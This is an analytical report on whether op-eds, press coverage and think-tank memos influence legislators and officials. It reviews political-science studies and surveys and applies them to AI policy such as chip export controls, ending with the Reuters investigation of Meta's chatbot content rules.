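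### How coverage can slow a bill

Even when press attention does affect a bill, it may not help it pass. Michelle Wolfe (2012) studied laws from the Congress of 2005–06 and measured how long each had taken from introduction to enactment. She used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a bill passes at a given moment if it has not passed already. In simplified form:

chance of passing now = usual chance for a bill of that age × effect of coverage

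Wolfe found that the more coverage a bill received, the more slowly it moved, even after she controlled for other factors. If the effect of coverage were 0.8, for example, a bill would have four-fifths of its usual chance of passing each week and would take longer on average. The effect weakened over time for heavily covered bills.

Her explanation is that coverage brings in new participants, who have their own ideas of what the problem is. Suppose a few committee members have agreed on a bill about chip smuggling. After a week of headlines, other members may see it as a bill about Taiwan, Nvidia's profits or the president's powers, and each may want an amendment.

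The political scientist John Lovett gave Grossmann a similar account in *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*. He said reporters start with party leaders but then look for members who disagree. Those members use the attention to promote their own versions of a bill, which makes it harder for leaders to put a majority together. In 2017, for instance, Republicans agreed on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, but moderates and conservatives publicly called for different replacements. "You can stop things in the media," Lovett said, but he thinks moving them forward that way is much harder.

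Mary Layton Atkinson, interviewed for the same programme, found that the tone of coverage can also reduce public support for a bill. In her experiments, everyone read about the same bill to increase school funding, but some read that it had caused a partisan brawl and others that lawmakers were trying to reach a compromise. Those who read about a brawl were more likely to think that lawmaking was broken, and many people turned against a bill for this reason even if they liked what it would do.

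But controversial bills also attract more coverage. Atkinson found that important laws passed by slim majorities got five times as much coverage as those with broad support. Controversial bills would probably take longer to pass anyway, so controversy rather than coverage may explain some of the delay Wolfe found. Her data also cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of coverage.

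Schuck's master's thesis, *Braking for Immigrants?* (2025), also included failed bills. When television covered illegal immigration heavily, bills passed more slowly and more of them died on introduction or in committee. In June 2018, coverage surged when the public learned that officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. The president reversed his policy, but none of the bills that members of Congress introduced in response got past the first stage. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that a president, who can act alone, will react faster than a legislature. However, immigration is unusually divisive, and publicity might do less harm to an AI bill with support from both parties.

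An author who wants a bill to pass quickly should probably publish before anyone has drafted it, while the problem still needs to get on the agenda. Once the bill has a sponsor and enough votes, another op-ed may mostly alert its opponents, and a memo to committee staff is safer. An author who wants to stop a bill should instead publish as widely as possible. A think tank that reports its press mentions to donors may find this advice hard to follow, because it has a reason to publish even when publicity could hurt the bill.

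### What organised interests gain from silence

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organised business does best when an issue stays out of the news. He compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, so politicians gain little by mastering them and tend to defer to managers' associations, which have expertise and lobbyists. Managers usually got the takeover rules they wanted, but they had more trouble over executive pay, which made voters angry.

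Model evaluation rules seem well suited to quiet politics. An AI company knows its models far better than any committee, and it can offer to help write the tests. A think tank that wants stricter tests than the company does may need publicity to get legislators to look beyond the company's advice. If Wolfe is right, that publicity will also slow the bill. The think tank may have to choose between a quick bill that the industry can accept and a slower one with more public support.

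Culpepper's cases come from corporate law, but Balles and colleagues found that House members sided with donors more often when disasters dominated the news, which fits his argument. Both are difficult to reconcile with the strongest version of the third view. Officials may well lead on issues that get little public attention, but press coverage can change whom they listen to.

### Whom state legislators follow

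American states also pass laws on AI, so it matters where their legislators get their priorities. In *Bottom Up?* (2026), Andreu Casas, Jonathan Nagler and their co-authors collected more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, written by state legislators, national politicians, news outlets and members of the public. They trained software to identify the topic of each message, then used time-series methods to see how state legislators' attention responded to that of the other groups.

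*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which describes a study by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that state legislators consistently took up topics that members of Congress were discussing. They also responded strongly to the public in their own states, especially to committed partisans who follow state politics closely, and moderately to regional media. Neither presidents nor national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had a substantial effect.

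This is mixed evidence for the third view. Legislators followed Congress more reliably than the press, but they also followed voters, who are not officials. A think tank that wants a state law on chatbots might do better with an article in a regional newspaper than in a national one, unless the national article first prompted members of Congress to discuss the issue. The study is a weak guide to legislation, though, because a tweet is about the easiest symbolic response a politician can make.

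### Proposals waiting for a problem

If officials set the agenda, a think tank can still have a proposal ready when they need one. In *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Grossmann (2024) interviewed the political scientist E. J. Fagan, whose book *The Thinkers* covers four American think tanks with close ties to a party. The Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute work with Republicans, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities work with Democrats. Fagan describes them as surrogate staff for politicians. They draft proposals, supply figures and provide people for government jobs. They do most of this out of public view, and some of them get only about a thousand views on a video.

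In Fagan's words, "almost everybody's an agenda taker, not an agenda maker". He tested whether the four think tanks published more on an issue when Congress took it up, and found that only Heritage did. The others kept working on their usual priorities and looked for chances to connect them to whatever Congress was doing.

The best chances often come in a crisis, when Congress has no time to design a solution. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress needed an anti-terrorism law quickly. Senator Carl Levin and his staff had already spent at least a year on a plan to stop money laundering through shell banks. The plan became part of the Patriot Act, although terrorists had made little use of such banks. Fagan believes think tanks work in the same way.

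Fagan's main example is the Affordable Care Act. In the late 1980s, Heritage wanted to insure people who were already ill while keeping private insurance, so it proposed requiring everyone to buy insurance, with subsidies for those who could not afford it. A Republican senator put the idea in a bill that failed in the 1990s, but Mitt Romney used the idea in Massachusetts, and Obama later built his plan on the same framework. In early 2010, the Democrats lost the Senate seat they needed to overcome a filibuster. Researchers at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote a memo explaining, in 13 steps, how to use a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. They gave it to the White House, and Congress used the procedure to finish the law. By Fagan's account, the memo was effective without an op-ed.

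The same think tank did use publicity in 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal the law. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, whose baby son had needed heart surgery, was attacking the repeal on television, and the think tank privately gave him policy details. Fagan thinks a monologue Kimmel gave that September was decisive in defeating the last serious repeal attempt. The think tank had used a private memo to get the law passed, so its turn to publicity to defend the law fits Lovett's view that publicity is better at stopping things.

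Fagan relied partly on interviews, and people at think tanks have good reason to remember their memos as important. The White House might also have found the budget procedure on its own. Fagan found that partisan think tanks did little work on science and technology, so an AI researcher may not be able to rely on the party ties that made these proposals useful, but may face less competition.

### Research that reaches officials without the press

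A think tank can also supply the research that government documents cite. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a Northwestern University working paper (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. The documents came from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations.

Kim and colleagues divided the documents cited by government bodies into those that cited scientific publications and those that did not. About 49,000 cited none, and most of those came from other government bodies. About 32,000 cited at least one, and think tanks supplied more of those than government bodies or international organisations did. The pattern was especially clear in Congress. Someone who wants to influence rules on AI evaluations might therefore do better to write a careful summary of the research on testing than an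 800-word article.

But the researchers also found that House and Senate committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were. Some committees were presumably looking for support for what they already wanted to do, as the third view would predict. The comparison also leaves out companies and lobbyists as sources. And the researchers did not measure press coverage, so they can't rule out that committee aides first heard of some of these reports from a newspaper.

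Researchers can also brief legislators directly. Adam Zelizer arranged briefings on bills in a legislature as an experiment, and told Grossmann that they persuaded some legislators to cosponsor bills. Others then followed their colleagues, an effect about 60 per cent as large as the direct one. A chip researcher who persuaded a few respected members in person could therefore gain support from others without publishing anything.

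### When officials recruit the author

People who think publishing matters can accept most of this evidence and still object that officials need the press too. Walgrave and Van Aelst point out that politicians often use the media to communicate with one another, and that many of their public messages are meant for colleagues. In *Media, political agendas and public policy*, Van Aelst (2014) similarly describes the media as linking politicians with others involved in an issue, so that they can respond to one another.

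Suppose an official at the Commerce Department favours location checks on AI chips but cannot persuade the rest of the department. The official encourages a researcher to write an op-ed, a senator reads it, and the senator's office asks the department why it has no such plan. The official had the idea first and the press followed, but the op-ed still brought in an ally the official might not have found otherwise.

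Sevenans's *One concept, many interpretations* cites interviews with politicians showing that an apparent reaction to the news sometimes began as a collaboration between a politician and a journalist. A researcher who compared only the dates of articles and bills would credit the press. Sevenans distinguishes between coverage that was necessary for a political initiative, coverage that only made it easier, and coverage that had no effect. In the Commerce Department example, the op-ed made the initiative easier. Most successful op-eds may have this effect, which is smaller than putting an issue on the agenda.

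Melenhorst studied a single bill, chosen because the press seemed especially likely to influence it, and interviewed the politicians and journalists involved. Coverage entered the legislative process but rarely affected the bill directly. Politicians mainly used it to reinforce positions they already held. This is good evidence against the idea that articles give legislators new opinions, but weaker evidence that articles make no difference, because a politician who can cite supportive coverage may win an argument they would otherwise have lost.

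Indexing gives officials a reason to recruit authors. If reporters include a wider range of opinion when powerful officials disagree openly, a dissenting official who speaks out makes it easier for outside critics to get published. Their articles can help prolong the dispute.

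## Do officials read these pieces, and does reading change their minds?

An op-ed can persuade an official only if the official reads it or hears about it from someone who has. Most of the evidence on what American officials read comes from the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. TRIP has surveyed current and former senior officials three times.

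| Survey | Officials covered | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | National security, under George H. W. Bush, Clinton and George W. Bush | 234 of 915 | About 25% |
| 2017–18 | Security, trade and development, under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama | 625 | Not given |
| 2022–23 | Security, trade and development, under George W. Bush, Obama and Trump | 291 of 3,579 | 8.13% |

TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys*, which summarizes the project's three surveys, gives response rates for only the first and third. The officials surveyed worked in the executive branch, so the results are more relevant to chip export controls, which the Commerce Department runs, than to the work of Congress or state legislatures. The last survey closed in January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, so none covers the years when AI became a major policy subject.

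### What officials say they read

The second survey, TRIP (2018), asked officials how important various sources of information were to their jobs. Newspapers and magazines were rated very important by 62.9 per cent, nearly as many as the 69.5 per cent who said the same of classified reports. The figure was 42.4 per cent for think tank reports, 35.5 per cent for articles in policy journals, 11.3 per cent for blogs and 2.1 per cent for social media. The 2011 results for newspapers and classified reports were almost the same. British officials may have similar habits, since On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, describes a study in which they ranked research reports, newspapers and magazines highest.

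This is encouraging for people who write for newspapers, but TRIP asked about newspapers as a whole. An official may read the front page to anticipate reporters' questions and never look at the opinion pages. It is also unclear how respondents classified Foreign Affairs, since some would have considered it a magazine and others a policy journal.

Short articles do have one clear advantage, which is that they are quick to read. In the 2017–18 survey, 56.1 per cent of officials said lack of time was a very significant obstacle to their colleagues' use of academic work, while only 10.9 per cent said the same of its being too quantitative. In 2011 an official asked to name research that was of no use to policymakers wrote, "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages." A 750-word op-ed is well under that limit, unlike a sixty-page report on location checks.

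For the third survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) asked how think tank researchers should contribute to policymaking. Respondents could choose several answers. About 72 per cent chose media interviews and 88 per cent chose publications, but only a third chose lobbying Congress. Officials therefore seem comfortable with think tanks using the press, but the question did not measure whether media interviews persuade them.

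The low response rate makes even this uncertain. The 202 people who chose media interviews are fewer than 6 per cent of the officials TRIP contacted. Officials who like researchers were presumably more willing to fill in their questionnaire, and 29 per cent of those who answered had held a position at a think tank or private foundation.

### An article that most of them had read

In 1993 the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in Foreign Affairs that the main conflicts of the future would be between civilisations rather than states. He also made the argument in a New York Times op-ed and later in a book. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) asked national security officials about this "clash of civilizations" thesis, and 90 per cent knew it. Of those who did, 64 per cent had read the Foreign Affairs article, 39 per cent the book and 32 per cent the op-ed. About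 half had heard about it from colleagues.

Huntington reached more of the officials he was writing for than most authors ever will. Yet only 32 per cent of those who knew his thesis said it influenced their work, and only 37 per cent were even somewhat confident that it was right. When Avey and Desch asked for an example of social science that was no use to policymakers, four officials named Huntington's thesis. Even so, 69 per cent called it at least somewhat useful. An argument can help people organise their thoughts even if they reject it.

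Avey and Desch asked the same questions about five other ideas. The table's last two columns are percentages of the officials who knew each idea.

| Idea | Knew it (%) | Had read opinion pieces on it (%) | Said it influenced their work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash of civilizations | 90 | 32 | 32 |
| Democracies do not fight one another | 56 | 67 | 47 |
| Mutual assured destruction | 99 | 65 | 56 |
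| Counter-insurgency by protecting civilians | 70 | 82 | 65 |
| States respond mainly to the balance of power | 69 | 49 | 54 |
| Leaders weigh expected costs and benefits | 21 | 38 | 45 |

Counter-insurgency was the idea officials had most often read opinion pieces about, and the one they most often said had influenced them. But the US Army and Marines had already put it in their field manual and were using it in two wars, so many of these officials would have had to work with it whatever the newspapers printed. The op-eds may have followed the policy, as the third view would predict. The wording of the question also varied between ideas, and for Huntington it was about a single op-ed, which helps explain the low figure.

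Avey and Desch nevertheless concluded that publicity helps. Duncan Green, an adviser at Oxfam, quotes them on an LSE blog as writing that a scholar's broader visibility "enhances influence among policymakers more than his or her academic standing". This supports the second view, though Huntington's case fits it poorly. He was exceptionally visible for a scholar, yet most of the officials who knew his thesis said it did not affect what they did.

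Officials may care more about how many experts agree than about any one expert. In a small experiment in the 2017–18 survey, TRIP told officials, at random, that 52, 74 or 93 per cent of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States. The share who said this would make them more likely to support the policy rose from 27 per cent in the first group to 56 per cent in the second and 77 per cent in the third. Avey, Desch and colleagues (2021), in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy*, concluded from the survey that scholarly findings can shift officials' views.

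The officials were predicting their own reaction to an unnamed policy that nobody was arguing against, so 77 per cent is probably much too high. The differences between the groups are more informative, and suggest that a chip researcher who can show that most specialists support location checks will be more persuasive than one who argues the case alone, however well.

Officials also look for research to support policies they already favour. About four in five respondents thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic work as external support for a policy. Some of the articles officials read and cite will therefore have had no effect on their decisions.

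### Five op-eds and two audiences

Coppock and colleagues, who compiled the figures on Cato's op-eds, ran two randomised experiments to test whether reading an article changes people's minds, which surveys cannot show. They used five published op-eds, all arguing for libertarian positions, with their original mastheads, headlines and bylines. The articles criticised spending on Amtrak, defended climate sceptics, proposed a flat tax, called for vouchers to replace the government's health service for veterans, and praised Wall Street. Senator Rand Paul wrote the one on tax and Cato scholars wrote the other four.

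For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of the op-eds, chosen at random, or nothing. Everyone then answered questions about all five subjects, so the researchers could check whether an article about trains changed only views about trains. They asked the questions again after 10 and 30 days, without showing the op-eds again.

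For the second experiment, the researchers emailed 32,498 people whom they considered political or policy professionals. About 7 per cent took part. The researchers offered no payment because many officials are not allowed to accept gifts. They left out the climate article because they expected a small sample, and followed up only once, after 10 days.

| Result | Mass sample | Elite sample |
|---|---|---|
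| Participants | 3,571 | 2,181 |
| Average immediate effect (standard deviations) | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Smallest and largest effects (standard deviations) | 0.28 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.57 |
| Immediate rise in agreement with the author | 20 points | 12 points |
| Effect left after 10 days | About half | About half |
| Effect left after 30 days | About the same as at 10 days | Not measured |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views on a subject varied to begin with. On the main seven-point question for each subject, the articles moved the mass sample by 0.43 to 0.92 points, which is a large effect for a few minutes' reading. People of all parties moved towards the author's position, though on average Republicans in the mass sample moved further than Democrats.

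The researchers had expected the effects to keep shrinking after the tenth day, but the effects held steady. They tentatively suggest that an op-ed makes readers think of certain considerations first, which wears off within days, and that readers also learn something from it, which lasts longer. But 30 days is short compared with the time a legislature can spend on a bill, and the researchers didn't measure the professionals' views after day 10.

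To count how many people "agreed" with an author, the researchers combined the answers on each subject into a scale and divided it in the middle. They note that they had not planned this measure in advance. If they had divided the scale at the 25th percentile, agreement in the elite sample would have risen by 6 points instead of 12.

A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, corrects ten errors, none of which changes a conclusion. The article's text gave the number of elite participants as 2,169, but the correct figure, shown in its own table, is 2,181. The article also overstated the statistical significance of one elite result, on the flat tax, and said that the professionals read for 25 to 45 seconds less than the mass sample, when the average difference was 17 seconds.

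The professionals spent about 31 seconds longer than the mass sample on the veterans article, but it changed their views less than a quarter as much, so lack of attention can't explain the difference. The professionals may already have known more about the subject, which would be discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade specialists.

### Who counts as elite

The "elites" Coppock and colleagues wrote to included congressional and state legislative staff, but also journalists, television producers, think tank scholars, law professors, trade association employees, and Wall Street traders and bankers. The article's main results pool all these groups, so a trader whose opinion of Wall Street improved counts as much as a Senate aide who changed position on a tax bill.

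The elite average also depends heavily on the Wall Street article, which had by far the largest effect. Without it, the average falls from 0.28 to 0.19 standard deviations. The Wall Street article was also the most persuasive in the mass sample, so it may have been the best of the five, and a think tank should not assume its own op-eds will do as well.

Two of the three researchers, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, worked at Cato, which paid the participants in the mass sample. Cato publishes hundreds of op-eds a year, so it has an interest in finding that they work. But it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, and they registered most of their analyses before running them. Their data are public, and whoever prepared the errata used them to recalculate the numbers. I think the study's setting is a bigger concern than its sponsor.

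In both experiments, the researchers gave people an article and asked them to read it. Newspaper readers skip headlines that bore or annoy them, and may see a reply the next day. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound for this reason. They cite an earlier field experiment that sent Virginia residents free newspapers and found little change in their views of political events, though recipients became more likely to support the Democratic candidate for governor. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that enrolled 4,423 registered voters. Covert AI persuasion is very different from an op-ed, but the result is another reason to expect smaller effects outside a survey.

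### The price of a changed mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change a reader's mind with an op-ed:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share persuaded)

They put the readership of a typical op-ed in a large outlet at 400,000. This comes from circulation figures and a guess that at most one in four readers of an opinion section reads any given article. In their most favourable case, an op-ed costs $5,000 and persuades 20 per cent of its readers:

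$5,000 ÷ (400,000 × 0.20) = about 6 cents

In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000, reaches half as many people and persuades 10 per cent of them:

$50,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.10) = $2.50

They consider anything from 50 cents to $3 per changed mind reasonable. These figures use the immediate effect, and about half of that was gone after ten days, so a lasting change of mind would cost roughly $1 to $6, which is still very cheap by the standards of political campaigns.

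But the people whose minds change are mostly ordinary newspaper readers. The researchers estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2 per cent of American adults and shifts national opinion by 0.02 percentage points. A think tank that wants a new rule on chip exports needs to persuade perhaps a few dozen people, and the cost per mind changed is little evidence of whether any of them saw the article.

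### Emails about AI to state legislators

In one experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email messages about AI to more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, and others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The comparison group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

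The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The difference was too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics, such as wrongful arrest, did as well as messages about economic and technological competition in both parties.

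The finding suggests that legislators will look at an article about AI that does not mention China, which is good news for think tanks that write about civil rights or child safety. It also suggests that writing about technical subjects need not be technical. A chip researcher, for example, might open with a smuggler's route rather than a table of processing speeds.

However, a click or a webinar registration doesn't show how a legislator will vote. It may also have come from staff, who read much of an office's email. The percentages are also relative. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain description, a 28 per cent increase would bring the number to about 13. An email from a think tank also differs from an op-ed because it arrives without an editor's approval or any sign that colleagues and constituents are reading the same thing.

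Offices engaged more in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Fewer states lack such a law now than in 2021, and legislators know much more about AI. The politics have also changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking as having appeared bipartisan and examines how partisan triggers can change that. Today, the parties might respond differently to the same emails.

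### The odds for a single op-ed

A rough calculation can show how these findings fit together. Suppose the chip researcher publishes one op-ed on location checks in a major newspaper, and consider one official who works on export controls:

chance of changing the decision = chance the official reads it × lasting shift in opinion × chance the official is decisive

**The numbers that follow are illustrative.** Say the official looks at that newspaper's opinion pages on 60 per cent of days and reads one op-ed in four. The chance of reading this one is then 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. For the lasting shift, take the 12-point rise in agreement among Coppock's professionals and halve it, which gives 0.06. "Decisive" means that the outcome would be different if this official changed sides. Say the chance of that is 1 in 100. Then:

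0.15 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000

Each of these three inputs could be badly wrong. The next table gives a low and a high value for each, and shows how the answer changes while the other two stay fixed.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official reads it | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| Lasting shift in opinion | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 5,600 |
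| Official is decisive | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 220 |

The third term, how much depends on the official, matters most. Doubling any of the three terms doubles the answer, but an author can improve the first two only so much. Even if the official were certain to read the article, the chance would rise less than sevenfold, and officials differ by far more than that in how much depends on them. The AI OVERWATCH Act passed in committee by such a wide margin that no single member could have changed the result, but an undecided official who can grant or refuse a licence might settle the matter alone.

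Op-eds can change minds cheaply, but changing a decision costs far more. If an op-ed costs $25,000 and has a 1 in 11,000 chance of changing a decision, the cost per changed decision is about $280 million. At 1 in 220, it is about $5.6 million. Chip export decisions can involve billions of dollars, so $5.6 million might be a bargain for somebody, but $280 million probably isn't, at least if the article's only purpose is to change that decision.

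Several officials may read the same op-ed, and chances this small can be roughly combined by adding them. Twenty officials like the one in the middle column would bring the odds to about 1 in 560. Readers also pass articles on. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers share AI bill language in a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators". A member who posted an op-ed there could reach colleagues who would not have seen it in the newspaper, and they might trust it more because a colleague shared it.

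Other factors further reduce an article's chance of influencing policy. Opponents also publish articles arguing the other side. Avey and Desch found that the gap between what scholars produce and what policymakers need is widest at the top of government, so the most decisive officials may be the hardest to persuade. And an official who agrees with an article in a survey may still not act on it at work, where they have a boss, a budget and earlier commitments to consider.

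The calculation leaves out any effect on the agenda or the author's career. For persuasion alone, it suggests that a think tank should focus less on circulation and more on who will make the decision and whether that person is undecided. A meeting or memo would often work better than an op-ed. An op-ed makes more sense when nobody outside the department knows who is deciding.

### An experiment that could settle it

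Nobody has yet assigned op-eds to officials at random and then recorded what the officials did. Adam Zelizer's experiment with bill briefings shows how such a study might work. He told Grossmann that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave about 75 state legislators four randomly chosen briefings each. For any bill, he could compare the legislators he had briefed on it with those he had not.

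Researchers could do the same with op-eds in Congress. They would need about thirty op-eds, each supporting a different pending bill. On the morning each one appeared, they would send it to a random half of the 535 congressional offices, then count how many offices in each half cosponsored the bill, proposed an amendment or raised the subject at a hearing. If 5 per cent of offices would have cosponsored a bill anyway and the op-ed raised this to 6 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 16,000 office-bill pairs, which is roughly the number thirty op-eds would supply.

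A larger version of the study could send some offices the same argument in a private memo. If the memo worked as well as the op-ed, publication would have added nothing to the argument, which would count against the first view. If the op-ed worked better, that would suggest officials care that an editor chose the piece or that other people are reading it.

Offices that did not receive the article could still see it in the newspaper, so this design would understate the effect of publishing. To measure that effect, editors would have to accept two op-eds on comparable subjects and flip a coin to decide which to print, much as the outlets in the King experiment used a coin flip to decide when their articles ran. The researchers should also define success beforehand because, as Sevenans notes, scholars disagree on what "media impact" means.

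Even this would measure only what individual offices do, because final decisions are too rare to study in the same way. If an op-ed raised the chance of a favourable decision from 50 to 51 per cent, researchers would need about 39,000 decisions with an op-ed and as many without one to detect the difference. No government makes that many decisions about AI. To find out whether an article changed a particular decision, researchers have to reconstruct who made it, when they made up their minds and what they had read by then.

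## Did publication change particular AI decisions?

Most time-series research on the press and legislatures does not cover AI. The main exception is Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), which examines who led Congress's attention to AI from 2017 to 2019, and on which aspects of the subject. Schiff's study of federal strategy documents found that talk of ethics seldom became specific policy.

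### Who led Congress's attention to AI

Schiff collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, which he took to represent the public. He added 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, and used keyword lists to find three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. A message could use more than one frame.

The share of Congress's messages about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, and the share that discussed competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public's tweets about AI, the share that discussed ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent, so those tweets probably didn't draw Congress to ethics.

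Schiff's first model compares two groups within the same week. In simplified form:

Congress's messages = expected number + b × public messages

The expected number comes from an ARIMA model, which accounts for trends and for busy weeks tending to follow one another. The next table gives b as a percentage of an average week, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the leading group's messages or articles. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

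| Leading group → following group | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public → Congress | 22.4* | 20.2* | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| New York Times → Congress | 13.1* | 18.0* | 13.6 | 3.7 |
| Congress → New York Times | 8.5* | 9.0* | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Congress → public | 2.4* | 1.7* | 2.8 | 1.4 |

This model cannot show which group moved first within a single week. Schiff's second model, a vector autoregression, extends the logic of a Granger test to all three groups, predicting each group's attention to AI from the attention of all three in the previous two weeks. Public attention still predicted later attention in Congress, accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of its variation, but congressional attention did not predict later public attention. The newspaper's attention was a weaker predictor of later attention in Congress, and the result was borderline, with a range of plausible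 values that included zero.

Schiff concludes that the public led federal policymakers on AI in general but, among the three frames, only on innovation. The general claim is better supported than the claim about frames. The estimates for innovation and ethics, 20.2 and 13.1 per cent, are fairly close, and Congress sent only about two messages a week in either frame, so chance could explain the gap. A safer conclusion is that the evidence of a public lead is clear only for innovation.

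Accounts that tweet with the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the general public, and presumably include companies and researchers as well as enthusiasts. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress. The effects are also small in absolute terms, as the 22.4 per cent is about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress.

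The results for The New York Times matter most to op-ed writers, but they are weak because Schiff counted an article as using a frame if it contained a single keyword. More than 90 per cent of the paper's articles on AI contained one for innovation, so his data reveal little about whether a newspaper can change how Congress frames AI. His dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), also drew on press coverage, but concluded that the public had little part in shaping concrete solutions and that the early agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". If that is right, the press may matter mainly as one of the places where officials come across experts' ideas.

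### Who writes the op-eds

Experts write a lot of the opinion articles on AI, at least in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published up to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in companies 15, politicians 14, and campaigning or other non-governmental groups 10. Academics and company employees co-wrote the other four.

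The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, especially articles about short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition. Only 11 of the 74 were mainly about long-term or existential risk. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of these, and one mathematician wrote four. The paper's breakdown by risk gives slightly different totals for most groups of authors (for example, 12 articles by politicians rather than 14), so small differences between groups mean little.

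Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the Swedish debate on AI. That fits poorly with Bennett's theory of indexing, since editors were printing warnings that no politician made on those pages. AI may have been too new for the parties to have positions for journalists to index. But a count of authors can't show whether the Swedish parliament paid attention. Politicians can also influence a debate without writing op-eds, and much AI lawmaking was happening at the EU level rather than in Stockholm.

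### Four questions for a single case

Averages like these cannot show whether one article changed one decision. For that, it helps to ask four questions:

1. Did publication come first, before the people deciding had committed themselves?
2. Does the decision contain something specific to the article?
3. Do the decision-makers name the article?
4. Would the decision have come anyway?

Documents can usually answer the first three. The fourth takes judgement, and the answer depends on what else was pushing in the same direction.

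Some answers are much stronger evidence than others, which a version of Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds that the article mattered = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if it mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

The numbers here are illustrative. An article that influenced a decision must have been published before it, but on a busy subject perhaps 80 per cent of decisions would follow some article anyway. Coming first therefore multiplies the odds that the article had an influence by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A detail in the decision that only one outlet had published is far better evidence. If half of the influential articles left such a trace, and 1 in 100 of the others did, finding one multiplies the odds by 50.

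If officials don't mention an op-ed, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them, because they seldom credit op-eds. If they name 30 per cent of the op-eds that influence them and 2 per cent of those that don't, the absence of a mention multiplies the odds that an op-ed had influence by 0.7 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.7.

### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report* (Godoy, 2025), Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them earlier in the month. The investigation therefore first changed Meta's own rules, before the story was published.

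Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next morning. His letter, included in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), announced an inquiry by the Senate subcommittee he chairs. It identified the document by name and asked for every draft. Hawley quoted a rule under which a chatbot could tell an eight-year-old that the child's body was "a work of art". He cited "reports" without naming Reuters.

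Ten senators from both parties, including Hawley, sent Meta a second letter on 19 August, which Senator Schatz's office (2025) published. Three of the letter's ten footnotes cite Reuters stories. The senators also objected to rules on images of elderly people being kicked, another detail from the leaked document.

All four answers support the view that the Reuters report prompted Hawley's inquiry. Hawley was already pursuing Meta and had recently held a hearing on its dealings with China, so he might well have investigated the company over something else. But he could hardly have demanded a document by name before anyone outside Meta had reported that it existed.

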